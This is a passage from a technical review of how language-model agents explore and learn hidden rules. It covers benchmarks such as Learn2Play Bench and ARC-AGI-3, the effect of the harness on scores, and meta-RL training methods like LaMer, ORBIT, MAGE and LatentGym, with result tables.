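Yin and colleagues also tested whether models used each answer to choose the next query. They gave three models two versions of the circuit and cipher tasks. In one, the model saw each answer immediately. In the other, it saw the answers only after its last query, so it had to follow a fixed plan. Accuracy was about the same in both versions, and they conclude that the models could not adapt their exploration.

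The models may have ignored the answers when choosing queries, but the experiment doesn't show how much this hurt their performance. A fixed plan of queries can be enough for several of these tasks, such as the cipher that needs one query. Yin and colleagues also criticize o4-mini for testing a circuit by switching on one input at a time, but they recommend this method in their appendix and add further queries only for circuits with long chains of gates. O4-mini scored zero on the circuit it tested this way, perhaps because it needed more queries with several inputs switched on, or because it reasoned badly about the answers it had.

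When the researchers raised the query limit to 20 and allowed a second attempt at each test question, average accuracy rose by more than 10% for algorithms, circuits and puzzles, but hardly at all for the other three task types. Telling models to reflect on earlier feedback had no consistent effect.

### Learning a game over several attempts

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard does not. The agent knows its goal and the available actions, but has to discover what the actions do. A trial consists of five episodes of the same game, or ten for the five hardest games, and the agent can use what it learned in earlier episodes. This resembles an RL² trial, except that nobody trains the model on the games.

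The researchers ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that lets the model use files and run programs. They also tested two of the models in their developers' own scaffolds. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI or code. The table shows selected results on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated score for a game. The gain is the change in score from the first few episodes of a trial to the last few.

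| Player | Best episode | Average episode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
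| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Every model improved with experience, and most did better than the average student. Li, Qiu and colleagues emphasize that the best students had higher peak scores than any agent. But the "best student" is a different person in each game, the top scorer among more than 20, while each agent's score is an average of three trials. Taking the best of 20 or more trials would raise the agents' scores too.

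The researchers suggest that people explore more widely than agents. After their score fell, the top three students in each game beat their previous record in the next episode 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents running Opus 5. The human figure comes from only 39 drops, so this difference could be chance. The evidence is clearer that the agents repeated themselves more. The similarity between their action sequences in consecutive episodes was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the students, on a scale where 1 means identical.

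In half of the games, the situation changes between episodes but the rules stay the same. These games resemble the test of swapping a bandit's arms, because an agent that has memorized its winning moves will fail when the situation changes. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and learns his tastes from what he accepts. In several episodes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested saltiness.

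To measure the effect of these changes, the researchers also ran a version in which the situation never changed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per episode in that version, but only 2.2 when the situation changed. Opus 5's gain fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. One episode of SynergyCorp, where the player has 30 actions to please a series of bosses, may explain the difference. Opus 5 had learned to predict what a boss likes from the objects on the boss's desk, and it reached the maximum score of 137. Sonnet 5 used up its actions testing each new boss from scratch and scored 67.

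### Keeping the record or a summary of it

Li, Qiu and colleagues also compared ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. For this comparison, they used a simpler scaffold that calls the model for every action.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, average | Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| The full record of actions and feedback | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
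| Short lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| A rewritten prompt and a program that tracks the game (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Sequences of steps from successful episodes (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the agents learned from experience, because they differ only in memory. Without it, neither model improved.

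The full record also did better than most summaries with Kimi K3, but with Opus 5 it was not the best on any measure. A full record can therefore work better than a summary, but not reliably. With Opus 5, keeping the full record cost about $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion's lessons.

In the older bandit study, a summary helped. The difference may be that a bandit player needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm, so a short summary loses nothing useful. In an unfamiliar game, an agent doesn't know in advance which details will matter, and if it throws away the original evidence, it can't go back to it when a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

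In GemForge, for instance, players combine ingredients to make gems. One EvoTest agent tried combining jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its prompt for the fifth episode then banned all combinations of higher-value gems, including ones the agent had never tried. The run's score had stopped rising two episodes earlier, so the ban can't explain why it was low, but the ban would have kept the agent from finding anything better.

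### What can the agent remember between moves?

Memory within a single task matters at least as much, and the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also compared pairs of games and considered two probably too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

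An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game, so trying everything at random scores poorly. People can solve all the games, but when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same unpublished games. With the Standard harness, the model has to select what to record in its notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and shortens long histories by replacing older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

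OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can lower a model's score. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that the harness can limit scores.

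Because the model's weights are frozen, it can reuse its conclusions about the rules only if they are in its context. Otherwise, it has to work them out again. The Standard harness therefore tests both whether the model can infer the rule and whether it writes down the right things. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Much of the apparent failure to learn was therefore due to the model not remembering what it had already worked out.

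This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of raw histories in Learn2Play Bench. Compaction is also a form of summary, but OpenAI compared it with deleting old moves rather than with keeping a complete record. OpenAI also didn't report a separate score for each of its two changes.

The choice of harness also affects measured progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

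Astra also explored efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes recorded the player's position and what the player was carrying, as in "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another scaffold that let it run code, Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions about a maze game with what happened. Astra was testing its understanding of the game against new evidence, which Yin and colleagues had not seen any model do well in 2025.

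A near-perfect score doesn't show where this ability came from. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that models had probably seen large numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks, so they had less to work out during the test. It cites a Gemini model that used those puzzles' colour code although the prompt never mentioned it. Training on many similar games could have helped Astra in the same way. Astra would still have to infer each new game's rules, but from a narrower range of possibilities. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much real work.

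Astra's score of 76.2 on Learn2Play Bench is consistent with its ARC-AGI-3 result because ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with typical players, while Learn2Play Bench compares them with the best possible or best known play. The average student's best episode on Learn2Play Bench scored only 43.6.

### Three ways to fail

An agent can fail a task with a hidden rule because it never collects the evidence, because it draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence, or because it knows the rule but doesn't apply it properly. A low score alone doesn't distinguish these failures, and each calls for a different remedy.

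Gemini 2.5 Pro's one-letter messages are an exploration failure, because even perfect reasoning could not have worked out the cipher from them. Agents also stop exploring once they find something that works fairly well. Whether that is a mistake depends on how many attempts remain, as with the look-up in the eleven-armed bandit.

The EvoTest agent was wrong to ban combining gems, because one failure is weak evidence about combinations it had not tried. This kind of mistake can also lead an agent to stop testing. After a failed combination, an Opus 5 agent in OpenCode decided that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. Because it had stopped testing, it could not discover its error. An agent can guard against this by checking what else would fit the evidence. Opus 5 did so in Model Auditor,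 where players predict the output of an unknown machine, and scored 100. It fitted a formula to its observations, then used algebra to check whether any other formula would fit them equally well.

In Haunted Inn, where the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos, Opus 5 failed in the third way. It had stated the relevant taboos correctly, but it gave each guest whichever room was safe at the time and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next episode, it planned to keep some rooms free for difficult guests. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a simpler mistake of this kind in the black-box tests, when it recognized that an object was swinging in simple harmonic motion but miscalculated where it would be.

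Researchers could measure poor exploration, poor inference, and poor use of the rule separately by giving the agent increasing amounts of help. In an invented example, an agent solves 40% of games alone, 70% when given a better explorer's observations, and 90% when told the rule. Poor exploration then lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points, poor inference by 20, and poor use of the rule by 10. The same comparison would work for coding agents, where the better explorer's observations would be test results and file contents, and the rule would be the exact requirement.

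## Does training on hidden variation teach agents to adapt?

Language models with fixed weights often gather the wrong evidence or fail to use what they find. Several groups have tried to fix this by training models on tasks with hidden variables, mostly using small open models and simple games. A model may score higher after training because it got better at the game in general rather than because it learned to adapt. The most useful comparison is therefore with a model trained on the same games without a reward for carrying evidence forward.

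### Learning from single games

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (February 2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues introduced a method called PAPRIKA. They built ten groups of text tasks that each hide something, such as a secret word, the layout of a minefield or the solution to a murder. In one group, the model guesses the rule behind a grid pattern, sees what that rule produces and revises its guess.

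Llama 3.1 8B attempted most training tasks 20 times each. For each task, the researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They trained the model to imitate successful attempts and then to prefer the better attempt in each pair. This is offline training, because all the attempts came from the original model. It can strengthen a good strategy only if the original model sometimes used that strategy.

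Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left one group at a time out of training. With bandits left out, training on the other groups raised how often the model picked the best arm from 42.25% to 62.25%. The same test showed almost no gain on the code-breaking game Mastermind. Part of the improvement may come from following instructions better, since a badly formatted answer counted as a failure in many of the games. Still, the bandit result suggests that training on single episodes can teach a model something about gathering evidence that carries over to a new game.

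### Giving early attempts credit for later success

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let the agent try the same task several times and trained it on the whole series, much as RL² does. Their method, LaMer, works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
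3. The environment returns to the same starting state. The agent tries again with its earlier actions and reflections in the context, for up to three episodes in total.
4. The trainers credit each action with the reward that follows it in its own episode, plus a discounted share of the reward from later episodes. They also train the reflections, using the reward from the next episode.

The return for an action at step t of episode n is

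G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ γ^(m − n) · g(m, 0)

where g(n, t) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of episode n, and the sum runs over all later episodes m. The discount γ is 0.6 and a success pays 10. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the actions in its first episode therefore earn about 3.6 and those in its second about 6, ignoring the discount within episodes. Ordinary training would give both failed attempts nothing.

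Early success still earns more reward, so exploring first reduces how much the agent can earn. If the agent spent its first episode only on exploring and were then certain to succeed in the second, its reward would be 6. Three independent tries with a 40% chance each also have an expected reward of about 6, so the agent should give up its first attempt only on tasks where a single attempt would usually fail.

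The comparison agents trained on independent attempts, using several standard algorithms. The strongest algorithm was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. It used 24 attempts per task, while LaMer used eight trials of up to three episodes each. LaMer's training took about twice as long because the episodes in a trial must run one after another.

Both agents started from Qwen3-4B. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, played on a small board with three hidden mines; and Webshop, the simulated online store. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

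| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | GiGPO with LaMer's memory, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads the GiGPO agent by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) When the GiGPO agent also sees its earlier attempts and reflections, the leads are 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, so access to memory explains only part of the difference. On the first attempt, however, LaMer does worse than the GiGPO agent on MineSweeper and Webshop, so the GiGPO agent is the better choice for a user who needs the first attempt to work.

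Jiang and colleagues also varied the discount and what the agent kept in memory. A discount of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from 0.9. Keeping only the reflections gave the best results on all three tasks (56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%). Keeping only the record of actions gave 34.8% on Sokoban, below ordinary training, so assigning credit across episodes was not enough by itself. Summaries worked less reliably in Learn2Play Bench, but those models had not been trained to write them.

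### Why did Sokoban improve?

In MineSweeper, a failed attempt reveals where a mine is. A Sokoban player sees the whole board from the start and the prompt explains the rules, so LaMer's gain on Sokoban must come from something other than identifying hidden state.

The agent can still learn from a failed attempt what it could have worked out but didn't, for example that a certain push leaves a box stuck in a corner. Reflecting also gives the agent room to plan, which probably helped because Jiang and colleagues had switched off the model's extended reasoning. The low score without reflections supports this explanation.

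LaMer's attempts were also more varied than the ordinary agent's. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban slightly raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the chance that at least one of several would succeed. An agent that varies its attempts can do better over three tries without learning anything from the first two. If each LaMer attempt had an independent 42.4% chance of success, 81% of boards would be solved within three tries, far more than the actual 55.9%. Real attempts aren't independent, because boards differ in difficulty, but success within three tries still doesn't prove that the agent adapted. The same applies to MineSweeper and Webshop. Erasing the LaMer agent's memory between attempts would show how much of its gain depends on what it learned from earlier ones.

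Some of LaMer's gain over GiGPO comes from playing better on the first attempt. With Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer solved 17.6% of Sokoban boards on the first attempt and GiGPO solved 5.9%. After three attempts, the figures were 20.3% and 6.3%, so most of the difference existed before either agent had feedback from a failed attempt.

### Harder tasks and new games

LaMer kept its lead when Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. At the hardest settings, it led by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. They also trained agents on four types of chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and tested them on two others. LaMer scored 81.0% on cooling objects and 50.2% on placing two objects, against 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. But it led by almost as much on cleaning as on cooling (90.2% against 67.9%), and both agents had practised cleaning.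 The lead on new chores may therefore reflect a better household agent overall. Cooling an object is also much like heating one, which was in the training set.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between different games. Their method, ORBIT, trains an agent on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with hidden habits. The agent plays three episodes of the same task, keeps the full transcript, and earns a point for each success. ORBIT has no separate reflection step, but the prompt includes an instruction to use what the agent learned in earlier episodes.

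The new games were Mastermind and a maze in which the agent sees only the squares next to it. The comparison agent trained on the same five games, with a reward for single episodes. Success rates in the third episode with Qwen3-8B, in percent, were:

| New game | Before training | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 45 | 55 |
| Mastermind | 27 | 21 | 59 |

The Mastermind result is the strongest evidence that training across episodes helps. Each episode allows only three guesses, so the agent usually has to combine clues from several episodes, which single-episode training never rewarded. The transfer is fairly close, though, because Wordle players also work out a hidden sequence from clues about earlier guesses.

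In the maze, single-episode training improved performance by 23 points, while ORBIT improved it by 33. Single-episode training also produced most of the increase in exploration. After failing the first episode, the untrained agent visited an average of 1.64 new positions in the second, compared with 4.11 for the single-episode agent and 4.69 for the ORBIT agent. These averages cover different mazes because each agent failed different ones, but they suggest that an agent can learn to try something new after a failure without training on repeated attempts.

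Larger models gained more from ORBIT, mainly in the later episodes, and a version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2 on average. To compare model sizes, Lin and colleagues picked the saved version of each model with the best third-episode score, which probably inflates those results somewhat.

### When the opponent is the hidden variable

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained agents to adapt to opponents. In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the agent plays several games against the same opponent without knowing its style. MAGE rewards improvement from one episode to the next. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards in three episodes, the improvements add up to

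R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so, before discounting, only the last episode counts. An agent can lose the first two games at no cost if that helps it win the third, whereas ORBIT gives equal weight to every success.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with MAGE, with GiGPO and with their own run of LaMer. Final success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
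| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

LaMer did worse than ordinary training on three of the five tasks, including two where its developers had reported large gains. One possible reason is that the agents in this study could reason at length before acting. With ordinary training, they solved 71.9% of Sokoban boards, compared with 44.1% in Jiang and colleagues' study. If reflections help mainly by giving an agent room to plan, they should help less when it already plans. Chance may also matter. All the scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test runs per task. LaMer would then have trailed by four runs on Sokoban and twelve on Webshop.

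The poker result shows no benefit from adapting. MAGE and ordinary training both reached what Yang and colleagues describe as the theoretical maximum, and untrained agents were already at 64.8%. An agent therefore had little to gain from learning its opponent's style.

Yang and colleagues also tested the agent against a stronger tic-tac-toe opponent that it hadn't faced in training. The agent's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over the episodes. This is weak evidence that it identified the opponent, since a fixed strategy can draw every game of tic-tac-toe. On unfamiliar Webshop tasks, MAGE reached 96.1%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training, although better shopping skills could account for some of the difference.

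One of their ablations is relevant to how trainers should vary a hidden fact. When they compared games against different opponents within one group, tic-tac-toe success fell from 67.2% to 54.7%. Mixing the two parameter names in one group helped in the earlier example because the names were equally hard. But opponents differ in strength, so an attempt's score in a mixed group depends partly on which opponent the agent got.

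### Different tasks with the same secret

The agents above mostly repeated a single task. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents ten different tasks in a row that share a hidden rule. In its number-guessing game, the agent looks for a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told whether each guess is too high or too low. Every number in the series comes from a small set, such as 137 and 793, but the agent doesn't know this at the start. Once it notices the pattern, it can try those two numbers first.

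LatentGym has seven environments of this kind, and the experimenters can adjust three sorts of difficulty:

- **Solving one task.** A range of 10,000 numbers is harder to search than a range of 100.
- **Inferring the hidden rule.** A set of ten recurring numbers takes longer to discover than a set of two.
- **Using the rule on later tasks.** Knowing that the answer is one of two numbers in 1,000 helps a lot, while knowing that it is one of ten in 100 helps much less.

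The prompt can omit any mention of the rule, hint that there may be one, or state it. After each task, the agent is told whether it succeeded and, in some setups, what the right answer was.

Mittal and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. When the prompt didn't mention a rule, the models often solved each task from scratch. In one series, Gemini's output included the fact that the previous nine numbers had all been between 1461 and 2278, but its first guess was 5365. Stating the rule sometimes lowered a model's score because it followed the rule so rigidly that it neglected the task. These failures didn't always lower the score by much. Each guess deducts 0.02 points, so a plain binary search over 1,000 numbers earns about 0.82, compared with about 0.97 for an agent that uses the pair.

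The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with single-task training, which rewarded one task at a time, and with cross-task training, which rewarded the total over all ten. The table shows the average reward on the first and last tasks of a series. The first-task figures were calculated from the published final rewards and percentage changes.

| Environment | Single-task training, first to last | Cross-task training, first to last |
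|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 0.35 to 0.31 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Mastermind | 0.62 to 0.51 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Hangman | 0.58 to 0.55 | 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Word ladder | 0.90 to 0.88 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Choosing the best candidate | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| Wordle | 0.62 to 0.24 | 0.55 to 0.61 |

Number guessing gives the clearest sign of adaptation, because both agents start at the same level and only the cross-task agent improves. It still plays poorly, though, as its score of 0.63 is lower than binary search would get. In Wordle, cross-task training led to 91% more total reward, but mainly because the single-task agent got much worse as the series went on. That agent had never trained with finished games in its context, and the growing transcript may have hurt its play. Some of the benefit of cross-task training therefore comes from learning to handle a long history, whether or not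 the agent infers the rule.

On hidden rules that the agents hadn't trained on, cross-task agents still earned 26% more than single-task agents on average. The exception was the candidate game, in which the agent sees 20 scores one at a time and must accept one without going back. In training, the best candidate was first, at position 2, or the only one with a score above 0.6. In the test, the scores always rose, so the agent only had to wait for the last one. The cross-task agent earned 4.31 of a possible 10, slightly less than the untrained model's 4.33. Like Wang and colleagues' bandit players, it seems to have learned to look for the kinds of pattern it had trained on.

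Transfer to a new environment was weaker. Agents that trained on three environments earned 14% more reward than the untrained model on a fourth. Mittal and colleagues don't compare this with single-task training on the same three environments, so the gain could come from better play in general. In number guessing, the agent's reward fell over the series, from about 0.35 to 0.32.

One experiment separated exploration from the use of evidence by having one agent play the first few number-guessing tasks and another continue with the same history. Later reward rose by 0.7% to 17.4% when the cross-task agent gathered the evidence, and by 13% to 30% when it used the evidence. Training therefore mainly taught the agent to act on what it had seen. Better exploration can help only a little in this game, because solving a task reveals one of the recurring numbers however the agent finds it. In other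 environments, exploration sometimes mattered more.

Training with less feedback also transferred better. Agents that always saw the right answer after each training task had less practice at gathering evidence themselves, and they lost about half a point of total reward when testers withheld the answers. Agents trained without the answers did about as well whether or not testers provided them.

### What do the games show about ordinary agentic training?

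Coding and tool-use agents usually get one episode per context, so their training most resembles the single-episode training in these comparisons. That training taught agents some adaptation to unfamiliar bandits and mazes, but little or no adaptation on Mastermind or over a LatentGym series. Training with hidden variation within an episode can teach an agent to look for evidence in that episode, but carrying lessons from one attempt or task to the next seems to require training on several attempts or tasks together.

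The lack of repeated attempts may matter less in software than in the games. A coding agent can edit, run a test and edit again within one episode, and ordinary training gives all those steps the same final reward. It therefore already rewards an early failure that helps the agent succeed later, without LaMer's additional term. Gehring and colleagues' training on contest problems worked this way. Unlike LaMer's agents, however, an agent repairing software usually tries again without conclusive evidence that its previous attempt failed.

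None of the five game-training projects tested its agents on software repair, so their results don't show whether exploration learned in games carries over to coding. Evidence about transfer between environments in general is also limited. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate trained agents on tasks and interfaces like those in training. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to prepare agents for long deployments, describes a lack of training aimed at the ability to keep learning.

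*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared training environments by how well agents did elsewhere. Training on Sokoban prepared agents for SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld did. The paper recommends environments that require complex planning and contain rich information about their state, with small random changes to that state and step-by-step reasoning during training. Nothing in Sokoban is hidden, so the agents probably benefited from practice at planning or careful reasoning. Such practice could also make an agent trained on games better at coding, even if the agent hasn't learned to identify hidden variables.
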